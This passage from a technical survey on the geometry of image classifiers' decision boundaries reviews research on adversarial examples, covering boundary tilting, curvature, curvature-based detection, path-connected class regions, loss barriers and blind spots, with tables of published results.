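At 85 degrees the boundary is more than 11 times closer to the means than at 0 degrees, yet the classifier is just as accurate. The shortest adversarial perturbation points almost entirely along the second coordinate, in which the data hardly vary. The problem therefore can't be detected from test accuracy. Tanay and Griffin calculate a similar case in which the variance along the tilt direction is a millionth of the variance along the other direction, and boundaries tilted by 9 and 81 degrees disagree on only 0.2% of the data.

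Images have many directions of low variance, and a classifier can use them to fit its training data more closely. In an experiment on MNIST 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin trained a linear support vector machine with seven strengths of regularisation, which discourages close fitting. The deviation angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest at intermediate strengths. With weak regularisation, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the weights looked like random noise. Bell and colleagues' single-layer networks fit this pattern, since heavier penalties on the weights made them harder to fool.

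Tanay and Griffin offer the theory as an alternative to Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, in which many tiny changes add up in high dimensions. They object that the original score also grows with the number of dimensions, so the perturbation's relative effect stays the same. When they enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, fooling the classifier on 99% of them still took a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel. However, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that smaller changes per pixel were enough to fool deep networks at higher resolutions. Their larger photographs contained real additional detail, whereas the enlarged digits contained only interpolated pixels and a little noise.

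Another of their examples shows that a linear classifier need not have adversarial inputs. In 100 × 100 images, the left half was random noise and the right half was either all black or all white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, so its answer changed only if the shade of the right half visibly changed. When the researchers replaced 5% of the images with pure noise and trained without regularisation, the classifier fitted these images too. Its boundary tilted strongly, and barely visible perturbations then fooled it.

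Boundary tilting explains why a classifier can be accurate and still have boundaries close to its data. Sutton and colleagues object that, like several other accounts, it doesn't rigorously explain why random perturbations much larger than adversarial ones fail to change the classification. Tanay and Griffin argue informally that a random perturbation is unlikely to point toward the boundary in high dimensions. The √n calculation supplies the missing rigorous argument for a flat boundary, since it still applies when the boundary is tilted.

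More seriously, the mathematics covers only linear classifiers with two classes. Tilting a flat boundary can't produce the one-sided persistence profiles seen on ImageNet or explain why the log-odds test succeeds. Overfitting also doesn't fully explain the vulnerability of deep networks, since untrained convolutional networks with random weights are already vulnerable.

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for locally linear networks. Under certain constraints on the weights, a training input is farthest from the boundary when the gradients of the logits point along the input. Gradients at an angle to the input bring the boundary closer, much as tilting does.

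### Distances in many directions

A single crossing angle describes the boundary at only one point. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) instead measured how far an image can move in many random, mutually perpendicular directions before its predicted label changes. On MNIST, it used 784 directions, enough to span the input space, and followed each one both ways. On CIFAR-10, it used 1,000 directions in a 3,072-dimensional space.

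They compared natural images with the output of three attacks: FGSM, their own OptMargin, and a low-confidence version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that stops as soon as the label changes. OptMargin looks for a small perturbation that fools the network on the image and on 19 shifted copies of it, which leaves some room between the adversarial image and the boundary.

In typical examples from the low-confidence attack, a short step in nearly every direction led back to the original class. If the boundary were flat, at most half the directions could cross it, because the opposite of any direction that approaches it leads away.

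Majority votes over noisy copies support the same conclusion. Near a flat boundary, such a vote would restore an adversarial image's original label at best about half the time, by chance. He and colleagues took votes over 100 copies and recovered the correct label for 95% of low-confidence adversarial images on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, using an Inception-ResNet network and 450 images, the vote was correct for 64% of adversarial images and 66% of natural ones. The original class must therefore fill more than half of the region around many of these adversarial images, at least at the noise levels used.

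This finding doesn't extend to adversarial images deeper inside the wrong region. With OptMargin, the vote was correct for only 1% of images on MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, OptMargin changed images by a root-mean-square average of 1.13 grey levels, compared with 0.82 for the low-confidence attack, so evading the vote required only a small additional change.

OptMargin images were still less robust to random noise than natural images overall, but the two groups overlapped. On MNIST, no threshold on the smallest or the median distance separated them well. He et al. therefore trained a small neural network to detect adversarial images from the full list of distances and the classes found on the other side of the boundary. The table gives the detector's error rates when trained and tested on the same attack, for image classifiers with ordinary training.

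| Dataset | Attack | Natural images flagged | Adversarial images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | low-confidence Carlini-Wagner | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| MNIST | OptMargin | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 7.0% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | low-confidence Carlini-Wagner | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | OptMargin | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 20.0% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | low-confidence Carlini-Wagner | 1% | 0% |
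| ImageNet | OptMargin | 4% | 3% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 39% | 41% |

The ImageNet figures are rough, since the detector was trained on 350 images and tested on only 100. Still, the poor results for FGSM suggest that an adversarial image far enough past the boundary can be about as far from the surrounding decision boundaries as a natural image is. He et al. also found that FGSM images on ImageNet were much more robust to random noise than images from the other two attacks.

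The detector's performance also depended on which attack was used to train it. After training on low-confidence images, it missed 74.1% of OptMargin images on MNIST and 56.8% on CIFAR-10. Measuring 1,000 distances took about 70 seconds per natural image on the slowest network. He and colleagues left open whether an attacker could imitate the distances around natural images.

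## Curvature of the boundary near natural and adversarial inputs

Near a flat decision boundary, at most half of all directions from an adversarial image lead back to the original class. For some adversarial images, however, He and colleagues found that nearly all directions do, so the boundary near those images can't be flat. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) measured the boundary's curvature near natural images and found that it was almost flat in most directions but, on balance, bent slightly away from the image. Paiton and colleagues later reached a similar result with a different method.

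### Defining curvature

For an input x with label i, near the boundary with class j, let F = zᵢ − zⱼ be the difference between the two logits. F is positive on x's side of the boundary and zero on the boundary, and its gradient ∇F is perpendicular to the boundary. The second derivatives of F form an n × n matrix H, the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point.

For a unit vector v that runs along the boundary, the normal curvature is

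κ(v) = −vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖.

The plane that contains v and ∇F cuts the boundary along a curve, and |κ(v)| = 1/r, where r is the radius of the circle that best fits this curve. The minus sign makes κ(v) positive where the boundary bends towards x, partly wrapping around it, and negative where it bends away. After a sideways step of length u, the boundary is about κ(v)u²/2 closer to the side of x than a flat boundary would be.

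At each point, the boundary has n − 1 principal curvatures κ₁, …, κₙ₋₁, which describe how it bends along n − 1 perpendicular directions in the surface, called the principal directions. The mean curvature κ is the average of the principal curvatures.

For example, suppose that class i fills a ball of radius r and that F(x) = r² − ‖x‖². The Hessian is then −2 times the identity matrix, the gradient at the surface has length 2r, and every normal curvature is 1/r. For an input outside the ball the two classes swap roles, so every curvature is −1/r. Any boundary that bends away from the inputs on one side bends towards those on the other.

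These quantities are hard to compute. The Hessian for one ImageNet image has about 23 billion entries, so researchers usually estimate the mean curvature from random directions. Many image networks also use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so their boundaries consist of flat facets joined at creases and the Hessian is zero almost everywhere. One remedy is to measure how much the gradient changes over a small step, which detects the creases. Paiton and colleagues instead trained networks with ELU, a smoother activation function. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* suggests inferring curvature from the volumes of layers of different thickness around the boundary.

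### Why a slight bend matters under noise

The earlier approximation for persistence on the two sides of a curved boundary depended on K, the sum of the curvatures over all the directions along it. Measured from the input, that sum is (n − 1)κ, so a single formula covers both sides. At distance d, the label survives noise of standard deviation σ with a probability of about

Φ((d − σ²(n − 1)κ/2) / σ).

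The number of dimensions matters because it multiplies the curvature. The table gives the resulting 0.7-persistence for a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) at distance d = 1.

| Mean curvature κ | Matching radius | 0.7-persistence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 1,000 | no limit |
| −0.0001 | 10,000 | no limit |
| 0 | flat | 1.91 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1.36 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.24 |

For comparison, an all-black CIFAR-10 image is a distance of about 55 from an all-white one. A boundary with a radius of curvature of 1,000 in every direction would look flat in any two-dimensional picture, yet it cuts the persistence to about a third on the side it bends towards. On the other side, at κ = −0.001, the surviving fraction never falls below 99.3% in this approximation.

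A very small curvature is enough to favour the natural side. Where the boundary bends away from a natural image, the image's 0.7-persistence becomes unbounded once (n − 1)|κ|d exceeds about 0.14. For a CIFAR-10 image at distance d = 0.1 from the boundary, this threshold corresponds to a mean curvature κ of about −0.00045.

The approximation has two weak points. It assumes that the curvature stays constant as far out as the noise reaches, but at σ = 0.65 a typical noise vector on CIFAR-10 has a length of 36. It also assumes that no small group of directions accounts for most of the curvature. The shift due to curvature varies from one noisy copy to the next, with a standard deviation of σ²√(Σκₖ²/2). With κ = 0.001 spread evenly and σ = 0.65, this standard deviation is 0.017, far less than the 0.65 from the perpendicular part of the noise. If ten directions carried all the curvature, the standard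 deviation would be 0.29, and the formula would be only a rough guide.

### Mostly flat, with a few curved directions

The second weak point matters because real boundaries seem to concentrate their curvature. Fawzi and colleagues tested two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, by finding the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 random CIFAR-10 validation images and computing the principal curvatures there. Most were close to zero. Among the rest, the negative curvatures outweighed the positive ones.

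The boundary curves in many of the same directions near different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the principal directions with the greatest curvature near 100 training images and extracted the directions those images shared. The boundary was also strongly curved in these directions near images the researchers had not used. The leading shared directions resemble small striped patches, like the edge filters that image networks learn.

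They then measured how much of various changes to an image lay within the space spanned by the first 200 shared directions. The values below are fractions of each change's length, so 1 would mean that the change lies entirely within that space.

| Change to the image | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two natural images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
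| Small shift of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Random noise has 0.25 of its length in the 200-dimensional subspace because 200 is about 6.5% of the 3,072 input dimensions, and length scales with the square root of that fraction. Adversarial perturbations have 36% to 41% of their squared length in this subspace, while the difference between two natural images has only about 1%. A line between two natural images therefore mostly avoids the curved directions, unlike a line from a natural image to an adversarial one. LeNet also tolerated much more noise outside this subspace than inside it.

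This doesn't prove that curvature causes the vulnerability. A network's logits may change faster in these directions, which would increase both the curvature and the effect of a perturbation. *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2019) cites later work identifying the curved directions as the ones the network relies on to classify images.

Universal perturbations, which are single fixed changes that alter the labels of most images, provide stronger evidence that curvature matters. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, explain them by directions in which the boundary bends towards many images at once. An image at distance d from a boundary with positive curvature κ can reach it by moving sideways about √(2d/κ), whereas sideways movement never reaches a flat boundary. They also prove that if every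 image lies at distance 1 from the boundary, and the boundary has curvature of at least κ in most directions of an m-dimensional subspace, a universal perturbation exists with a length of roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ.

To test this, they estimated the most positively curved directions from 100 images and drew random vectors from the space spanned by these directions. On LeNet, such vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen CIFAR-10 images, and were a fifth as long as ordinary random noise would need to be to fool it on most images. Moosavi Dezfooli also reports a comparison that ignores curvature, with vectors drawn from the space of boundary normals. The best of these fooled LeNet on 65% of images. For the older network CaffeNet on ImageNet, the figures were 67.2% with curvature and 38% without.

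The boundary can bend towards an image in these few positively curved directions and still have negative mean curvature if it bends away in enough others. The effect of Gaussian noise depends mainly on the sum of the curvatures over all directions, but an attacker can choose the few in which the boundary comes closer.

### Detection by the sign of the curvature

A boundary that bends away from natural images must bend towards adversarial images just across it. Fawzi and colleagues turned this into a test that needs no training on adversarial images:

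1. For each class k other than the predicted one, consider the difference between the logit of k and the logit of the predicted class.
2. Estimate the mean curvature of this difference from random directions, using the gradient and Hessian at the image itself.
3. Average the result over all the other classes, and flag the image if the average is above a threshold near zero.
4. If the image is flagged, guess that its original class is the one with the highest curvature.

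Finding the nearest boundary point for every class would be slow, so the second step instead measures the curvature of a surface that passes through the image. This is a good substitute only when the image is very close to the boundary.

On CIFAR-10, a test based on the sign of the mean curvature at the boundary correctly identified 97% of natural images and 96% of DeepFool images for LeNet. For NiN, the figures were 94% and 93%. On ImageNet, the test was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet with the best threshold. It recovered the original label, out of 1,000 classes, for 92% of adversarial images for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19.

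Detection accuracy fell when Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the GoogLeNet perturbations by two and by five. Larger perturbations move the image further past the boundary, so the curvature at the image is a worse estimate of the curvature at the boundary. The image may also be closer to a different boundary. The researchers present the test as a complement to other detectors, which tend to have trouble with very small perturbations.

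A simpler test might have done about as well on the original perturbations. DeepFool images lie almost on the boundary, so checking for a small gap between the two highest logits would detect many of them. Fawzi and colleagues don't compare this test with theirs.

Moosavi Dezfooli argues that the boundary can bend away from natural images on both sides because these images are so sparse in the input space that two of them never lie on opposite sides of the same patch. If a dog image and a cat image did, the curvature would have opposite signs when measured from each. An adversarial image does lie across the same patch from its source. The test therefore detects that an image is on the side of the boundary where natural images don't normally lie, not anything unusual about the adversarial class region as such.

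### A contradiction over the sign

The 2017 preprint contradicts itself on the sign of the mean curvature. Its text describes the curvature as negative near natural images and positive near adversarial ones, but its table of CIFAR-10 results gives the percentages for positive curvature near natural images and negative curvature near adversarial ones. The 2019 thesis repeats both versions.

The text's description of the geometry is very probably right. It agrees with the detection procedure, which classifies inputs with low values as natural. The 2018 conference paper, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, also states that the boundary near natural images is biased towards negative curvature, and a footnote defines the sign relative to the image.

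A switch in definitions could explain the table. The preprint defines F as the logit of the image's own class minus that of the other class, and its curvature formula has no minus sign. Under these definitions, the curvature is positive where the boundary bends away from the image, as in the table. The detection procedure subtracts the logits in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. If the definitions were switched in this way, both sets of numbers describe a boundary that bends away from natural images.

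Paiton and colleagues raise a separate objection to this earlier work. They tested its formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1/r, and found large errors. But one of the formulas gives the n − 1 real curvatures correctly when the gradient is scaled to length 1. The reported error is then exactly 1/(rn) in every case, which is the error caused by including a spurious zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface.

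More seriously, the formula that Fawzi and colleagues print omits this scaling. It still gives the right normal curvature for any single direction along the boundary, but the average can include a contribution from the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Their code may have included the scaling. Paiton and colleagues, who derived their own formula, also found that the boundary tends to curve away from natural images in ordinarily trained networks.

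### Close boundaries in many directions

Paiton and colleagues also wanted to know how far the boundary is in directions other than the shortest one. For each image they searched for a small perturbation δ that minimises

1/L(x + δ) + c‖δ‖,

where L is the loss for the correct class and c sets the weight given to the perturbation's length. The perturbation had to change the label, keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, and be perpendicular to all the perturbations already found. The first result approximates the shortest path to the boundary, and later ones are generally longer. A better search might find shorter paths, so the distances are upper bounds.

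Earlier studies often clipped pixel values to the permitted range after choosing perpendicular directions, but clipping changes the directions. Paiton and colleagues repeated this procedure on 100 MNIST images, using the random directions of He and colleagues, and found that no pair of directions stayed exactly perpendicular. The distances that He and colleagues measured therefore don't sample the input space evenly, although this doesn't affect their majority votes over noisy copies.

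The main experiments used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, and two ResNet-50 models, one trained normally and the other trained adversarially with perturbations of l2 size 0.5. The search found 50 perpendicular directions for each image. For some of the first ten directions, the table shows how many of the 100 images changed label within a given l2 distance, as inferred from the published accuracies.

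| Training | Distance | 1st direction | 2nd direction | 5th direction | 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, a perturbation of 0.25 was enough to reach the boundary for 98 of the images in the first direction and 89 in the tenth. Adversarial training moved the boundary several times further away and made the first direction stand out more at small distances.

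Paiton and colleagues then searched for the boundary between these directions, using 100 random directions in subspaces spanned by up to 50 of them. The average distance to the boundary grew smoothly and sublinearly with the number of dimensions. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much further away between two of the original directions than along them.

A random direction in a 50-dimensional subspace moves backwards along about half of the original directions, so the search doesn't guarantee a nearby boundary there, which makes the smooth growth more informative. But the distances cover only directions that reach a boundary before a pixel value leaves the permitted range. In some subspaces, this restriction excluded up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary may be much further away in the excluded directions,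 so "close throughout a large subspace" is somewhat too strong.

These results are hard to explain with a single flat boundary. If the first direction were exactly perpendicular to such a boundary, every later direction would run parallel to it and never cross. Later directions could cross a boundary that curved towards the image, but in the ordinary network the mean curvature within these subspaces tended to be negative. Boundaries with other classes more likely explain many of the crossings, since the perturbed images received several different wrong labels. The first direction may also sometimes have missed the shortest path, so that later directions still pointed partly towards the same boundary.

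### Curvature at two kinds of boundary

Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the boundary between test images and their adversarial versions, and between pairs of test images from different classes. They used 50 images and ten directions per image. The mean curvature was higher at the adversarial boundaries.

"Higher" here most likely means larger in magnitude, because they also report that boundaries near natural images lean towards negative curvature in ordinarily trained networks. On this reading, the boundary bends away from the natural image more strongly where a line to an adversarial image crosses it than where a line between two natural images does. By the noise formula, persistence should then be more asymmetric across the boundary at adversarial crossings than at crossings between natural images.

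Individual points had both positively and negatively curved directions. Curvature was more extreme in the subspaces from the search than in random ones, much as Fawzi and colleagues found for their shared directions. A smaller check with a WideResNet-70, on ten images and eight directions each, gave similar curvature profiles. The training method affected distance and curvature far more than the choice between the two architectures did.

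Results on MNIST were broadly similar, with less curvature overall. The search was much harder because most pixel values already lie near 0 or 1, and it found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images.

### Flatter boundaries after adversarial training

Adversarial training flattened the boundaries in Paiton and colleagues' networks, both between natural images and near adversarial ones. It flattened them less in random subspaces, presumably because the boundaries were already fairly flat in most random directions.

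Moosavi Dezfooli had reported the same effect in a 2019 thesis and tested whether flatness itself makes a network more robust. Instead of training on adversarial images, Moosavi Dezfooli added a penalty on the curvature of the loss to ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, this made networks about as robust as adversarial training did, so flatness seems to contribute to robustness.

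But the penalty applies to the loss, which can become flatter without any change in the boundary. Making the network less confident could flatten the loss, as with boundary thickness. Lower confidence alone couldn't produce real robustness, so the penalty must also have changed the boundary. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the boundary bending less and how much from it being farther from the inputs.

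If curvature causes the difference in stability between natural and adversarial inputs, the difference should shrink as boundaries become flatter. Malik and colleagues found that noise shifted the features of natural and adversarial images by similar amounts in two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, which fits this prediction. They didn't measure labels or curvature, so other explanations remain possible.

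### Pockets, protrusions and gentle bends

Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial inputs fill large, continuous regions. They reject the idea of isolated pockets, which goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, and the idea of sharp protrusions in the boundary, which they attribute to Yu and colleagues.

In their measurements, the distance to the boundary mostly changed smoothly with direction, which is good evidence against isolated pockets. If adversarial inputs lay in small, scattered pockets, the distance should jump as the direction changes, and few random directions in a subspace should hit a nearby pocket. But 50 directions are only 1.6% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and the search chose those in which the boundary was close. The measurements also stop at the boundary, so they can't show how far the region of the wrong class extends beyond it. On MNIST, Paiton and colleagues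 noticed that most adversarial inputs lay in a thin region between the decision boundary and the limits of the pixel range.

Gentle curvature can explain much of the evidence that seemed to suggest adversarial images lie in pockets. Suppose that the boundary bends towards an adversarial CIFAR-10 image with a mean curvature of 0.001, and that the noise has σ = 0.5. About 78% of the noisy copies of an image exactly on the boundary would then fall in the original class. A majority vote over noisy copies would return the original class for adversarial images less than 0.38 past the boundary, but not for images further in. He et al. saw this pattern when their votes restored the labels of most adversarial images just past the boundary but hardly any of those slightly deeper. Adding noise to an image near the edge of the wrong class's region could therefore make that region look like a pocket even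 if it were enormous.

The case against protrusions is weaker. A boundary that bends away from a natural image bulges towards it, so the negative curvature that Paiton and colleagues found is a kind of protrusion, though how sharp it is remains an open question. A bulge could reasonably be called sharp if its radius is no larger than the distance from the image to the boundary. For most CIFAR-10 images in the ordinary network, that distance was 0.25 or less.

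In the thesis's plot of average principal curvatures, the axis runs from −0.04 to 0.02. A curvature of −0.04 means a radius of 25 in the units of the pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, even the most curved directions are almost flat at the scale of an attack. If they run from 0 to 255, as they do for the ImageNet perturbations in the same thesis, the radius is only about 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the boundary would be sharply curved in a few directions, as Bell and colleagues suspected, and nearly flat in all the others.

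## Connected class regions and loss barriers between inputs

Curvature describes the decision boundary around a single point, so it can't show whether a class region is one connected piece. Fawzi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by looking for paths inside the class region from adversarial images to natural images with the same label. They found one for every adversarial image they tested. But the network's confidence usually drops much further along the straight line from an adversarial image to such a natural image than along the line between two natural images. Some of that drop may come from what the images show rather than from the attack.

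### Finding a path inside a region

A region is path-connected if, for any two of its points, some continuous path runs from one to the other without leaving the region. To look for a path between two images x₁ and x₂ with the same label, Fawzi and colleagues use a recursive algorithm:

1. Take the midpoint m = (x₁ + x₂)/2.
2. If the network gives m a different label, add the smallest perturbation that restores the label of x₁ and x₂.
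3. Run the network on closely spaced points along the straight segments from x₁ to m and from m to x₂.
4. If all these points have the right label, stop. Otherwise, repeat the procedure on each segment.

The second step is a targeted attack on a blend of two pictures. The resulting path can therefore run through adversarial inputs, and how easy it is to find depends partly on how easy the network is to fool.

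They tested three kinds of image pairs on CaffeNet, with 1,000 pairs of each kind. Every pair contained a natural validation image and either a second natural image with the same label, an adversarial image made from a picture of another class, or random noise perturbed until the network gave it that label. The algorithm found a path for every pair. Results were similar for GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

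The paths were also nearly straight. They had about ten intermediate points on average, but were only 1.0001 times as long as the straight line between the images. A path of that length with a single bend in the middle would stray from the line by 0.7% of the line's length.

The class regions are connected but not convex, so the paths between some pairs of images had to bend slightly to stay inside. A random weighted average of two natural images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, so at most about 80% of the straight lines between such pairs can lie entirely inside the region. Averages of five or more such images usually fell outside it.

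Adversarial inputs are connected to one another too. *MoCo-EA* (2026) joined pairs of adversarial perturbations on ImageNet with curved paths, and almost every point on these paths still caused misclassification. Straight paths often failed when a perturbation had to work on two images at once.

### Why the paths are not proof

Fawzi and colleagues wrote in their 2017 preprint that a path "always exists", but in the 2018 conference version they wrote only that the evidence "hints" at this. The weaker wording is more accurate because the algorithm checks a finite number of points, about 10,000 along each path, and a thin region of another class could lie between two of them. Fawzi and colleagues consider this unlikely, especially in networks whose training limits the curvature of the boundary.

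The 1,000 successes in a row support a conclusion only about pairs similar to those tested. If more than 0.3% of such pairs had no path between them, that many successes would have had less than a 5% chance. The class region could still have disconnected parts where there are no natural images and where the attack never ends up. The test also doesn't measure how wide the connections are, because two large areas joined by a narrow corridor count as one connected region.

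Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, repeated the experiment on a small scale with a different search method. They connected the points of a path with simulated springs and moved them all towards lower loss. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, a straight line joined 19 of 25 same-class pairs and a curved path joined the other six. They didn't test adversarial images.

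Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that a network's class regions are connected if no hidden layer is wider than the input and the activation function is continuous, increasing and has outputs covering all real numbers. *Topological properties of basins of attraction* (2020) restates the result for path-connectedness, with the further condition that the weight matrices have full rank. The proof works backwards from the last layer, where the activations that favour a given class form a convex set. Under these conditions, tracing a connected set back through a layer always gives another connected set.

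In such a network, an adversarial input can't lie in a part of its predicted class's region that is disconnected from the rest. The theorem doesn't cover CaffeNet, because its ReLU activations are never negative and its first layer is wider than its input, with about 290,000 outputs for about 155,000 input values. Connected regions don't make a network robust. The regions of a linear classifier are convex, and therefore connected, but a tilted boundary can still pass very close to the data.

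### Looking for holes

A connected region can still have a hole, as a ring does. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested for holes by joining four images with the same label into a closed loop and trying to fill the loop with a surface on which every point keeps that label. The initial surface consists of weighted averages of the four images. If a patch of the surface contains a mislabelled point, the method divides the patch into four and moves any mislabelled new corners back into the region with a step like DeepFool's. A patch passes if every point on a sampling grid has the right label, or if all its corners do and are within about half a grey level of one another.

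The method filled all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each of six ImageNet networks, including two transformers. To check that the method could fail, Swaminathan and Akgün also ran it on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly failed to fill the loop when the hole had a radius of half a grey level or more, but it missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a grey level or less. It could therefore have missed small holes in the real networks too. The corners of the loops were all natural images, so the experiment doesn't show whether loops through adversarial images are equally easy to fill.

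### Loss barriers

If natural and adversarial images lie in the same piece, a difference between them has to come from something other than connectedness. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked at the loss along the path instead of the label. The loss for a class is −log p, where p is the class's probability. "Mode connectivity" originally referred to network weights, where paths of low loss often join separately trained networks. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

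1. Take two images, A and C, that both have a very low loss for the same class. Compute the loss at 1,000 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them.
2. Find the point B where the loss is highest. If the loss there is higher than at both ends, the line has a loss barrier.
3. Lower the loss at B by gradient descent, allowing only changes perpendicular to the line and penalising large or grainy ones. The result is B′.
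4. Compute the loss along the two straight segments from A to B′ and from B′ to C. If it rises above 0.001, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9%, repeat the procedure on each segment.

In their examples with two natural images, one round was enough. B′ looked almost identical to B, and the largest change to any pixel was only 1% to 5% of the image's highest pixel value. They then tried to join a photograph of a golf ball to a photograph of a revolver that they had perturbed until GoogLeNet labelled it a golf ball. After one round, both segments still had barriers well above the limit, and removing them took further rounds. The adversarial image therefore had a low-loss path to the natural one, but the path had more bends than those between two natural images.

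In a larger comparison, Vrabel and colleagues measured the barriers on straight lines between the inputs in 5,000 pairs of each kind, with five pairs for each ImageNet class. The gap in the table is the highest loss on the line minus the higher of the losses at its two ends.

| Measure | Two natural images | Natural and adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss, mean | 2.27 | 5.82 |
| Highest loss, median | 1.79 | 5.99 |
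| Gap, mean | 1.00 | 5.19 |
| Gap, median | 0.47 | 5.30 |

At the median peak, the probability of the class is about 17% between two natural images and 0.25% between a natural and an adversarial one. The gap between the peak loss and the loss at the worse end is a fairer comparison, because the two kinds of pairs start from different losses. Subtracting the mean gap from the mean peak gives an average loss at the worse end of 1.27 for the natural pairs and 0.63 for the adversarial pairs. Many of the natural pairs must therefore have included an image that GoogLeNet was unsure about or mislabelled.

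In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar drop on a ResNet-50. They measured the model's confidence in the target class along 1,000 lines from targeted adversarial images to natural images of that class. The median confidence was high at both ends and close to zero in between.

The published paper by Vrabel and colleagues has the same barrier figures as their 2024 preprint and adds examples from other networks, including a vision transformer. The researchers could also connect images in more heavily regularised transformers, but typically needed three or more segments. These models' lowest loss on a validation image was about 0.05, too high to meet the original definition of a low-loss image.

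### Is the barrier caused by the attack?

The two kinds of pair differ in more than the attack. A line between two natural golf ball pictures blends one golf ball with another. If A is a natural golf ball picture, K the revolver picture and δ the perturbation, the midpoint of the line from A to the adversarial image is

(A + K)/2 + δ/2,

which is half golf ball and half revolver, with the perturbation at half strength. The network might give "golf ball" a low probability there simply because the picture contains a revolver. Vrabel and colleagues themselves suspect that the barriers arise because the adversarial images started out in a different class.

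One control would measure the golf ball loss along the line from A to the unperturbed revolver picture. If this curve nearly matched the one for the perturbed picture until just before the end, most of the barrier would come from the revolver picture itself, and the perturbation would only produce the final dip. Another control would use natural pictures of other objects that the network mistakes for golf balls. If the barriers on the way to these pictures were similarly high, they would be a sign of misclassification in general, not of adversarial perturbation. Vrabel and colleagues report neither comparison, so their figures can't show how much of the extra height comes from the attack.

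This matters less for detection, since an attacker's image normally shows something other than its assigned label. A test based on barriers could work by checking whether an image's content fits its label. It might then also flag natural images that the network misclassifies, which could be useful but would count as false positives here.

### Blind spots

An image's content can change without creating a loss barrier. Balasubramanian and colleagues gradually turned a photograph of a goose into what looks like a photograph of a Scottish terrier, while a ResNet-50 continued to classify it as a goose with high confidence. They call the resulting images blind spots.

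Their algorithm, Level Set Traversal, moves the image towards the target picture in directions that barely affect the network's confidence. Let Δ be the difference between the target and the current image, and g the gradient of the loss for "goose". Each step changes the image x to

x + 0.01(Δ − (Δ·g/‖g‖²)g).

Subtracting the part of Δ that lies along g leaves the loss unchanged to a first approximation. Because the loss is not exactly linear, the algorithm also adds a small correction, at most 0.002 per pixel value, that lowers the loss again. It stops after 400 steps, or earlier if the confidence falls more than 0.2 below its starting value. Each step rules out only one of about 150,000 directions, so the image can still get very close to its target. If each step covered exactly 1% of the remaining difference, only 1.8% would be left after 400 steps.

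Confidence was usually also high along the straight line from the source image to the blind spot, even though the algorithm didn't follow that line. The table gives averages over about 1,000 ImageNet source images with five targets each. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer.

| Network | Root-mean-square difference from target | Confidence at source image | Confidence along straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
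| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary training | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial training | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the high-confidence region as star-like, with straight paths running from a source image towards images of many other classes. Confidence is less uniform between these paths. In triangles formed by a source image and two of its blind spots, average confidence was 0.56 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.83 for the adversarially trained one, so adversarial training made the network less responsive to some very large changes.

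A blind spot is also an adversarial image. For the ordinary ResNet-50, its root-mean-square difference from the real target picture is about two grey levels, and the largest change averages about 12. In the goose and terrier example, the blind spot is the terrier picture after a targeted attack towards "goose". There is almost no barrier between it and the goose picture, so adversarial images don't have to lie behind barriers.

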